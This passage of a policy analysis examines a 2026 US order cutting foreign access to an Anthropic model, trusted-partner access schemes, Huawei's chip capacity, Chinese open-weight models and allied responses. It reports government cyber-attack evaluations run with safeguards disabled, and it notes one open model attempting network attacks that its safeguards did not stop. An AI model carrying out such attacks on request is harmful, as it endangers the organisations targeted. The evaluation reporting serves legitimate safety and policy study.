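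Rozenshtein considers a narrower argument, that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. This could justify controlling those answers. To justify shutting out all foreigners, the government would also have to show that Fable's filters could not block such answers, which was the point in dispute.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may have little left to decide. BIS's November rule doesn't settle the legal question either, because it controls chips, not access to models. A later Commerce Secretary could therefore try the legal theory behind the June order again.

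Its weaknesses protected nobody in the meantime. Anthropic complied within hours, because it risked prosecution if it waited for a judge.

### How the order differed from the 2025 weight control

The Diffusion Rule had also covered models, through a control on model weights (ECCN 4E091) that BIS never enforced. The June order used different powers and restricted something other than model weights.

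| | Weight control of January 2025 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Sending a copy of the weights abroad | Any foreign person's use of the model |
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with some exceptions | Two named models from one company |
| Allies | Exception for companies from 18 countries | No exception |
| Notice | Published rule, four months to comply | Private letter, effective at once |
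| Result | Never enforced | In force for 18 days |

The 2025 rule did not restrict the use of models over the internet, so it would have allowed a bank in any middle-tier country more access to Fable than a French bank had in June 2026. The rule also set a numerical threshold that developers could check their next model against, whereas the June letter did not specify which abilities would lead to a similar letter to OpenAI or Google.

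### Who counts as a trusted partner

At Evian, diplomats used "trusted partner" to mean an ally that would be exempt from the ban. In the executive order, it means an organisation that the government and a developer choose to receive a model early. The second meaning prevailed in June. The organisations cleared on the 26th were American, and foreigners gained access only as their employees. Four days later, Anthropic was still asking the government to restore access for Glasswing's international members.

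During the summer, officials gained a say over the developers' own programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, would need explicit government approval. A White House official insisted that participation was voluntary and that the government does not approve releases, but developers that have seen a competitor lose its best product for 18 days may not feel free to decline. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski cited reports that other leading developers had agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

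The five major American developers also let CAISI test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Anthropic promised more after June, including earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and a share of its compute for government research. It will also tell officials about significant patterns of misuse, so they may learn what some foreign customers do with its models.

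These arrangements differentiate users by when they get a model and which version they get, more than by country. US agencies may see a model first. Approved partners get it next, or get a version with fewer safeguards. The public in most countries gets the version with more safeguards on release day, so an ordinary bank in Frankfurt has much the same access as one in Jakarta.

The order of access matters most in cyber defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that within 18 months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Early access lets an organisation look for its weak points before attackers have the same model, instead of starting on the same day as them. Foreign users also benefit when American partners repair widely used software, since everyone gets the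 update. But those partners are unlikely to examine software used only by a foreign organisation, such as a program that only the Spanish tax office runs.

Helping to test a model did not protect an ally's users from losing it. Britain's AI Security Institute examined Fable before launch, but British customers lost access on 12 June with everyone else. European law offers little protection either. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* notes that from August 2026 the EU could demand access to the riskiest models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for refusing. A company facing that fine in Europe and criminal penalties at home would probably obey Washington.

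Nothing that followed gave allied states a right to access. The EU asked for a guarantee when it joined Pax Silica in late June and did not get one. The 2025 exception for 18 allies no longer exists either. The trusted-partner idea has become a process in which American officials and developers decide on each organisation, and the threshold for which models it covers is classified. A foreign bank or agency may well get access, but its government can't insist on it or count on it for next year.

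### A power to plan around, or an improvised response

Woodward and Rogoyski interpret the order as a state closing a chokepoint, and they think the theory predicts the search for other suppliers that followed. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch". It looked worse because the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica while Fable was still off. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concludes that allies will have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases".

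In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that the cut-off was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally, whether the American concern was legitimate or the response misguided. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) offers a reason why it could look like one. The United States has no standard process for judging the risks of a frontier model and no proportionate remedies, so alarmed officials turn to emergency export controls.

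The evidence on motive favours Christakis and Rasser. Lutnick's known conditions for lifting the order all applied to Anthropic, and no public account mentions a demand on an allied government. Drezner's work is a reminder that states pressure their allies quietly, but, as Reiners argued, an administration set on coercing allies could have found a way that did less harm to American companies. American institutions regained access to Mythos first, which shows a preference for domestic users but does not amount to coercion.

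The motive matters less to a state estimating its risk of being cut off, because it loses the model whether an official wanted to punish it or was worried about a jailbreak. ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability* similarly argues that the demonstration of the power to cut off access matters more than whether the jailbreak was real. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Secretary was enough to cut off every foreign user, and a later Secretary with different aims could send the same letter.

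An improvised cut-off also gives the leader no leverage, because no receiving state could have prevented it by behaving better. It raises q, the chance of losing access after breaking the terms, and p, the chance of losing it despite complying, by the same amount. Suppose a state raises both estimates by 0.10, so that p goes from 0.05 to 0.15. The difference between q and p is unchanged, so the state has no more reason to comply than before. But the value of aligning falls from 85 to 75, while the value of hedging falls only from 82 to 78, so the state takes on a second supplier.

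There are reasons to revise the estimate by less than that. Fable had been public for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it heavily, and every other American model kept working. If the best American model is worth 100 to a state, the next best 80 and the rival's 60, the state loses at most 20 from an order like June's, and it would turn to another American model before a Chinese one. A standby arrangement with the rival would be worthwhile only if the state feared an order against all the leading American developers at once. The restriction on GPT-5.6 made that fear less far-fetched, but it delayed a new model rather than withdrawing one already in use.

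Fable was off for more than 430 hours, while a cloud contract that promises 99.9% availability allows less than nine hours of failure a year. Engineers can work around a broken server, but they can work around a legal order only if the company has another supplier ready.

The June order also hurt the United States, because it hit American customers and threatened confidence in the whole American industry. Rozenshtein thought this gave the government its own reason to settle quickly. That reason could weaken if developers learn to verify their users' nationality, because an official could then cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. Such an order would do less harm to the United States, so a threat to issue one would be more believable. The list of 26 June already made this kind of distinction among institutions.

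The motive for the June cut-off affects what would reassure allies. If officials were improvising, then published criteria, a notice period and a right of appeal would lower the risk for everyone. Days before the cut-off, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to write such a framework. The framework might lead to more interventions than before, but a foreign hospital can plan around a 30-day delay it knows about in advance. Better procedure would do little for a government that fears deliberate pressure, because officials could follow every step and still cut that country off. That government would need a commitment that limits what Washington may do to allies.

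## What rival suppliers can offer

How much an American cut-off would hurt a state depends on what the state could use instead. In late 2026, the alternatives are good for some layers of AI and poor for others. A government can download a leading Chinese model in an afternoon, but it would struggle to buy enough Chinese chips to fill one large data centre.

### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also several times more powerful. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 and Nvidia's to about 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

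Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, but Epoch AI expects it to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Chinese factories can't fit as many transistors onto a chip as TSMC can. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking more chips together, up to 8,192 in its newest system.

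The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of these to be used in chips this year. Of Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and half use slower memory, which suits only some kinds of work. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

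Chinese memory production should grow quickly after that. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but roughly as much AI compute as the whole world had at Stanford HAI's last count. A state that wants a fixed amount of compute for its public services will care more about how Huawei's output compares with that world total than with Nvidia's output.

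### One of China's largest sites

The shortage shows in the size of Chinese data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. Only two of the Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

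Horinger uses about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its computing equipment at 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at 946. Horinger therefore uses 18% as much power to get 7% as much compute. China has plenty of power, so this does not hold Horinger back, but Germany or Singapore would find it harder to accept.

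G42's November 2025 licence covered chips equivalent to 88,000 H100s, at Cottier and Bye's rate of about 2.5 H100s per chip. That is slightly more compute than Huawei had running at Horinger a year later.

### What is left for foreign buyers

Chinese companies want more Ascend chips than Huawei can make. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders after the developer DeepSeek released V4, a model tuned for Huawei's chips, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the older 910C was sold out there by August. Beijing adds to the demand. It discouraged Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's H200, a better chip, to steer them towards domestic ones, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026).

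Huawei is putting Chinese demand for its AI chips ahead of exports. In mid-September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) said that Huawei was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt and had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%. A few days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put its overseas rollout on hold as it struggled to meet demand at home. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, confirmed the shortage, and Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports him saying that the company had no plans for now to expand fully abroad.

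Even if Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, its foreign customers would get about 88,000 H100-equivalents in total, less than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed two middle-tier countries combined. Huawei therefore can't replace Nvidia for a country with plans like Malaysia's.

China could still provide a backup. A state with 50,000 H100s that wanted a tenth as much compute from China would need about 10,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, they would cost $200 million and take up less than 1% of Huawei's yearly production. Huawei could fill several such orders if Beijing wanted to favour particular governments, and Xu's wording does not rule that out.

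American chip sales to China also affect how many chips Huawei can export. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Chinese chipmakers will need until 2028 or 2029 to match the computing power of three million H200s. Chinese companies with that many Nvidia chips would need fewer Ascends at home, and could build data centres abroad that compete with American ones. Denying chips to China therefore helps bind third states for the next few years. It may have the opposite effect later, because a protected home market funds Huawei's next generations of chips. According to Huxiu, Nvidia has warned investors that its exclusion from Chinese data centres is helping competitors win customers and developers.

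### Good enough to run models, not yet to train them

DeepSeek has tried Huawei's Ascend chips for both training and running models. When it tried to train its R2 model on them, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how far Huawei's programming software lags behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek now plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times also reports that leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips but increasingly run the finished models on domestic ones.

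The hardware suits that division. To write each piece of text, a chip has to fetch much of the model from memory, so its speed often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Epoch AI compares Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's B300, at assumed prices of $20,000 and $40,000. For the same money, the two provide equal memory speed, but the Huawei chip does less than a third of the arithmetic. That makes it a reasonable purchase for running models but a poor one for training them. Huawei's price rises and weaker software make the real comparison less favourable to its chip.

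The software for Ascend chips is improving. DeepSeek has published tools that let programmers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, so customers have less code to rewrite when they switch. Huxiu expects this to widen the range of buyers. The tools are also free to foreign customers, and they make it easier for any state that can get Ascend chips to leave Nvidia.

### How good the open-weight models are

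The best open-weight models come from China, and they trail the best closed American models by months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap may be as long as nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation make progress harder for Chinese developers.

In July 2026, a joint British and American government assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 measured the gap in one field, cyber attack. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the first test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The second used a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through.

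| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that the model exploited fully, so that it could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on the browser test, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. Completing one attack in ten is also enough to worry a badly defended company, since an attacker can keep trying.

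The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but ordinary foreign customers don't get that version. Fable may refuse if a bank asks it to attack the bank's own network, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The gap between what the bank can use from each country is therefore smaller than the table suggests. It is largest for organisations that Washington would approve for a model such as Mythos. The results are also weak evidence about translation, office work or ordinary programming, where a state might hardly notice a lag of several months.

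The evidence on cost is mostly indirect. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that Chinese models perform at or near the frontier for a fraction of the price. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily and have good reason to look for the cheapest, so they are not typical of buyers such as ministries or banks. But their choices show that many people who compare Chinese models with others find the Chinese ones good enough.

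### The offers of June 2026

Other suppliers used the cut-off of Anthropic's models to advertise their own. On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai promoted its new model, GLM-5.2, as free of borders. Z.ai released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model a day later. In Japan, Sakana offered Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, also advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

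Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the three launches as responses to American policy. Training a model takes time, so at most the suppliers changed when they launched the products and how they marketed them. The products differ in how independent they would make a buyer. Rio built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, so the city would still rely on China for the next version. A customer of Fugu Ultra would need to know whose chips and cloud the service runs on, because a Japanese company that rents American servers could lose access to them.

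In an article for CEPA, James Lewis thinks the cut-off will send European and Asian customers to Chinese models because no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. He also expects China's low-cost chips to attract customers, but the shortage and the price rises make the chips much less attractive than the models.

### An open model still needs chips

Not everyone can use a published model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats a demanding model such as Kimi K3 as available only to users who can also get what is needed to run it. For most states, that includes American-designed chips, so Washington keeps some influence even over a government that uses only Chinese models.

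That influence applies to the government's next order of chips. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a state can run it on Nvidia chips it already owns. The November 2026 rule doesn't prevent this, because it counts compute supplied to Chinese companies, and a Malaysian ministry that runs its own copy of a Chinese model supplies none.

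Renting compute from China instead would be difficult, because Chinese companies are short of it and rent large amounts abroad. China could more easily supply the other parts of a data centre, since it leads in batteries, power equipment and networking.

### Whether China is a safer supplier

A state that turns to China because it fears an American cut-off would still depend on a foreign government. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's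 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it provides for simplified licensing of open-source exports. The exemption would protect a state's use of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, which anyone can already download. Access to their successors is less certain, because releasing them would still require a licence, and officials could refuse one for a model they considered too powerful to publish.

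Washington's June 2026 order stopped foreigners from using a model over the internet. The Chinese draft would not restrict such use, but a government that wanted a Chinese company to install a restricted model in its national data centre might have to wait for Beijing's approval.

Chinese companies might also decide to stop publishing their best models. A developer that is behind gains users and attention by giving its model away, but once it catches up, it has more to gain from charging. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could also restrict future models if someone uses a Chinese one to attack Chinese interests.

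American law could also interfere with the Chinese option. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, an association of small technology companies protested on behalf of 179 founders and firms. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a statement defending open weights on security grounds. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the models they rely on, and the means to run them, rather than trust that a download site will stay open.

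Neither the AI leader's government nor China's can take away a copy of a model that a state has already stored, though the copy will become outdated. China is the less dependable supplier of chips for now, even if its political promises are sincere, because Huawei can't deliver all the chips that customers in China have already tried to order.

### What a middle power can afford

Running a good model costs a state far less than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that secure national computing for government and essential services would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language adds a few million, and a team able to test and maintain such systems costs tens of millions a year.

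A government that spends half of a $100 million data centre budget on B300s at $40,000 each would get 1,250 chips, equivalent to about 3,100 H100s. Kimi K3 fits easily on a server with eight B300s, so the government could run about 150 copies, each serving many officials at once. This would be enough for a good deal of translation, case work and checking software for flaws.

Training at the frontier costs much more. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion and a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. The cost of a leading training run has grown at least 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a run costs $1 billion in 2027, a state that wanted to keep its place would need about $6 billion for a run in 2029 at the slower rate and $12 billion at the faster rate. Growth may slow as power and capital run short, but even then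 the state would need experienced researchers, few of whom are available to hire.

Matching an existing AI model gets cheaper over time because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would have cost a few million in 2026. A determined state can therefore build something like last year's model, though it has little reason to when it can download one.

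Several states could share the cost. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends that middle powers spread their AI infrastructure across like-minded countries, so that nobody controls every layer. The EU is best placed to try. It hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, and each of its planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 processors, so five would come close to the 550,000 at Colossus 2. But Europe would have to use all five together to train one competitive model, and member states that each want a site and a national company may prefer to divide them up. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry.

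Pooling doesn't solve the problem of chips, because Europe would still import the processors. Most national programmes import theirs too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the think tank CNAS in which about 70% of projects have a foreign partner, four-fifths of them American. A government that builds a national data centre to avoid relying on an American cloud company usually still depends on an American supplier for its chips.

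### Where American leverage is strong and where it is weak

The United States has the most leverage over states and companies that want to train leading models or keep adding large amounts of compute. On Epoch AI's projections, China won't be able to supply these buyers this decade. Chatham House doubts that chips are a lasting chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread, developers keep getting more out of each chip, and success depends increasingly on how widely a country uses AI. It cites DeepSeek as a company that adapted. But DeepSeek still trains mostly on Nvidia chips, and more efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips. Chatham House's point about wide use is stronger, because a country can put AI into its schools and tax offices without the newest chips or the best model.

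Control over access to the newest models gives the United States leverage, but only briefly. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a framework from the research organisation RAND, explains that an AI capability tends to become cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it, so export controls delay its spread for a limited time. If Ahmed's figure is right, a state shut out of a new American model might wait up to nine months for a Chinese equivalent. Those months could be dangerous for a bank whose attackers already have a similar model. Each American release renews the leverage, so the United States can keep threatening to withhold access for as long as its developers stay ahead.

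Supplying AI for everyday use gives the United States little leverage. If a state has its own chips and a stored copy of a good model, threatening to withdraw American models mainly gives it a reason to try Chinese ones.

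## How receiving states have responded

Outside the Gulf, governments have mostly accepted American terms on chips while funding alternatives. It is hard to tell whether those terms caused this behavior, because many of these governments were already friendly to Washington and uneasy about depending on it.

### Five indicators

Five kinds of evidence help to tell binding from hedging:

- the conditions a state accepts, especially any that cost it business with China;
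- its use of Chinese AI suppliers;
- its spending on domestic compute;
- its membership of US-led groups;
- what it changes after each American move.

Signing a non-binding declaration is weak evidence that a government is bound to the United States, because it requires little of the government. Turning away a Chinese supplier costs money, so a government that does this at Washington's request is probably bound to some degree. Spending on domestic compute suggests hedging, though much of that money buys American chips. Changes in a state's behavior after an American move are the closest thing to a test of cause, because the same state can be compared before and after.

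*Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which the think tank CNAS published in April and updated in August, is the widest source on spending and suppliers. It lists government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. To be listed, a project needs a formal government commitment, public money or resources, and a stated national purpose. If its budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. CNAS leaves out ordinary purchases of commercial AI services.

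### Malaysia complies on chips and refuses to exclude China

On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, spoke at the launch of an AI project that used Huawei's Ascend chips, six days after BIS had warned companies about them. Fortune (2025) reports that the project would also adapt models such as DeepSeek's for local use. Teo announced a plan to deploy 3,000 Huawei AI servers by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). The next day David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, cited her speech as a reason for repealing the Diffusion Rule. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without explanation, and the trade ministry said the project was not a government project.

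The project was much smaller than the headlines suggested. Developing Telecoms reports that the first cloud ran on eight Ascend chips, and that two companies, Skyvast and the Chinese firm Leadyo, planned to expand it to 3,000. Huawei, quoted by Malay Mail (2025), said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. Both accounts could be true if another company supplied the eight chips.

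Sacks treated the speech as proof that American limits push states towards Huawei. Eight chips in a private cloud are weak evidence of this, especially since the country caps never took effect. The retraction may be better evidence of American influence. Drezner's work suggests that successful pressure on a friendly state often leaves no public trace. But Teo's office gave no reason for the retraction, so any link to American pressure is a guess.

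Malaysia then introduced its own chip control on 14 July 2025, when its trade ministry announced that American AI chips would need a permit to leave or pass through the country (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025). The announcement came a week after reports that Washington might restrict chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand (Chee, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*, 2025).

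Malaysia's procedure is narrower than the announcement. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* explains that an exporter must submit an assessment form 30 days ahead if a chip meets the technical specification and the shipment may involve a restricted activity. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. According to Baker McKenzie, the legal basis is a catch-all clause for unlisted goods that someone knows or has reason to believe may help spread weapons of mass destruction. The directive is broader than the announcement in one respect, since it covers advanced AI chips from any country.

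Malaysia's permit rule helped Washington stop smuggling without requiring Malaysia to give up Chinese customers. The rule applies to chips that leave the country or pass through it, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Johor.

Sixteen months later, BIS put Malaysia on its licence list anyway. On 1 December 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the new rules without knowing who was importing the chips, and that he had asked Washington for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). A Malaysian official could argue that cooperation had gained the country nothing, but American officials could reply that if Malaysia did not know who held the chips, its own permit rule can't have caught much either.

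Malaysia's government first responded to the November rule by complying. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that on 18 November, the day before the American rules took effect, Johari told operators to follow them and promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects. He also said he had seen no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

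On 24 November, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that the curbs would not change Malaysia's ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026). He said that Malaysia leaned to neither side and that he generally found Beijing easier to deal with. He also wanted foreign investors to pay for any help they needed to protect their supply chains. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that a week later he accepted the chip rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. He specifically refused to stop China from investing and making chips in Malaysia.

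Anwar said Malaysia was enforcing the export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit. This trade may give Washington more influence than its supply of AI chips does, particularly because the November rule mentions import restrictions for governments that tolerate evasion. Malaysia is therefore bound in how it handles American chips, but it has openly refused a wider exclusivity condition.

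### Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan

Britain announced its largest recent step towards independence on 8 June 2026, four days before the cut-off. *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes a plan that reportedly costs £1.1 billion. It includes £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, due to open to researchers and start-ups in 2030, and £120 million for a programme to develop AI hardware. Of the £750 million, £400 million is for next-generation chips. The government planned to spend £150 million of that £400 million in the summer of 2026 on chips for running models, with British start-ups in mind, and the rest as more specialised designs mature.

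The plan uses public money to create a supplier that Britain does not yet have. £400 million would buy about 13,500 Nvidia B300s, at $1.35 to the pound and Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each. British designs may give less compute for the money at first, and the designers would still need a foreign factory. If TSMC made the chips, the foreign direct product rule could subject them to US export law even though they were designed in Britain.

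After the cut-off, Britain also tried to secure its place in the American system. Prime Minister Keir Starmer lobbied for continued access, and his AI adviser, Jade Leung, coordinated talks with Washington and Anthropic, hoping to get Britain onto a possible list of approved countries. Meanwhile, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued publicly that Britain needed its own AI capacity, and within a week the government had also funded an alternative to its present supplier.

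The EU also had its plans ready before the cut-off. In early June the Commission proposed a technology sovereignty package with a second Chips Act, a law on cloud and AI development, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy system. The cloud law would create a framework for judging how sovereign a service is. If public buyers had to favour services that scored well, this could matter more than a subsidy, because it would direct demand away from American companies every year. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that Europe wanted to avoid risky dependence on any single supplier, company or foreign country.

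Some member states also spend on their own projects, often with American suppliers. CNAS lists a €25 million extension of the French supercomputer Adastra, with 112 AMD processors in a system built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise. A French government document describes Adastra as contributing to the country's strategic autonomy. Spain has a $97 million centre for health AI in development, also backed by the EU. CNAS lists no chip supplier for it.

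The EU joined Pax Silica later in June, without a guarantee of supply. It has been moving closer to the American position on China, for its own reasons. Reiners describes laws to protect European markets and a Franco-German push in October 2026 for a power to close whole markets to Chinese goods. Europe is therefore looking mainly for European alternatives, though he thinks cheap Chinese open-weight models may prove irresistible.

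Canada has fewer resources to build its own AI and has looked for partners. On 14 June Prime Minister Mark Carney compared reliance on a few AI models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, and called for redundancy. By October, according to Reiners, Canada and the EU were looking to join forces to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. A joint market would be more attractive to a new supplier, and Washington would lose more by cutting off both than by cutting off one. But neither produces leading AI chips in large numbers, so a partnership could reduce their dependence on American models and cloud companies sooner than their dependence on Nvidia.

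Japan spends far more than most allies on national AI projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the August version of the index, finds that Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment in these projects, which it calls sovereign AI. Japan had unlimited access to American chips under the Diffusion Rule and has joined Pax Silica, so its spending can't be a simple response to exclusion.

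### India, Brazil and Indonesia

India has joined Pax Silica despite its tradition of nonalignment. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts eleven sovereign AI projects in India, more than in any other country. Four are infrastructure programmes added in the first half of 2026, including one of India's largest AI clusters. India also has working programmes for compute, models and data, which CNAS finds in only a handful of places. It presented the models Sarvam and Param2 at a summit in Delhi in February 2026.

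CNAS found national models built on Chinese ones in some countries, but India is not among them. India hedges against the United States by building domestic capacity, which also suits a large country with many languages and a difficult relationship with China.

The November licence requirement, the most direct American measure affecting Brazil and Indonesia, is only weeks old. The clearest earlier sign of hedging in Brazil is Rio de Janeiro's Qwen-based model of June 2026. It shows that a Brazilian public body finds Chinese models useful, but it is weak evidence about the national government's policy.

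| State | Conditions and US-led groups | Chinese suppliers | Domestic capacity | After American moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Chip permit rule, July 2025; tells operators to follow US rules | Withdrew Huawei announcement, May 2025; refuses to bar Chinese investors | Nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 | Complied at once in November 2026, then set a limit |
| India | Pax Silica | None in CNAS's list of Chinese base models | 11 government-backed projects | Was building before the June 2026 cut-off |
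| EU | Pax Silica, June 2026 | None of its members in CNAS's list | Up to seven AI gigafactories planned; national projects | Joined during the cut-off; exploring a partnership with Canada |
| Britain | Pax Silica; sought a place on an approved list | None in CNAS's list | £1.1 billion plan, 8 June 2026 | Lobbied for access within days |
| Japan | Pax Silica | None in CNAS's list | With the Emirates, nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment | Was spending before the cut-off |
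| Brazil | US licence requirement, November 2026 | Rio's city model uses Qwen | Large data-centre projects planned | Too early to judge |

### What people around the world use

Most people choose an AI service for themselves, so governments' choices account for only part of a country's AI use. The broadest comparison of American and Chinese services is a RAND study, *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, January 2026). It used estimates of website visits from the analytics company Similarweb to track seven American and thirteen Chinese providers in 135 countries from April 2024 to August 2025, as monthly visits grew from 2.4 billion to nearly 8.2 billion.

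American services received about 93% of visits in August 2025, but the Chinese share had risen quickly when DeepSeek released its R1 model that January. Visits to Chinese services rose from 136 million in December to 763 million in February. Their share of the world total went from 3% to 13%, then fell back to about 6% by August.

The Chinese share rose in every country in the study between 2024 and 2025. It passed 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11. In Yemen it went from 5% to 35%, and in the United States from 0.4% to 4.4%. The largest gains were in Russia and in parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America. Gains were small in Europe, Australia, and East and South Asia, where many countries are American allies or partners.

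This pattern could reflect political alignment, but income also matters. After R1's release, the Chinese share tended to be higher in poorer countries, with a correlation of −0.25 between that share and income per person. A link this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance, but a straight-line relationship with income accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries.

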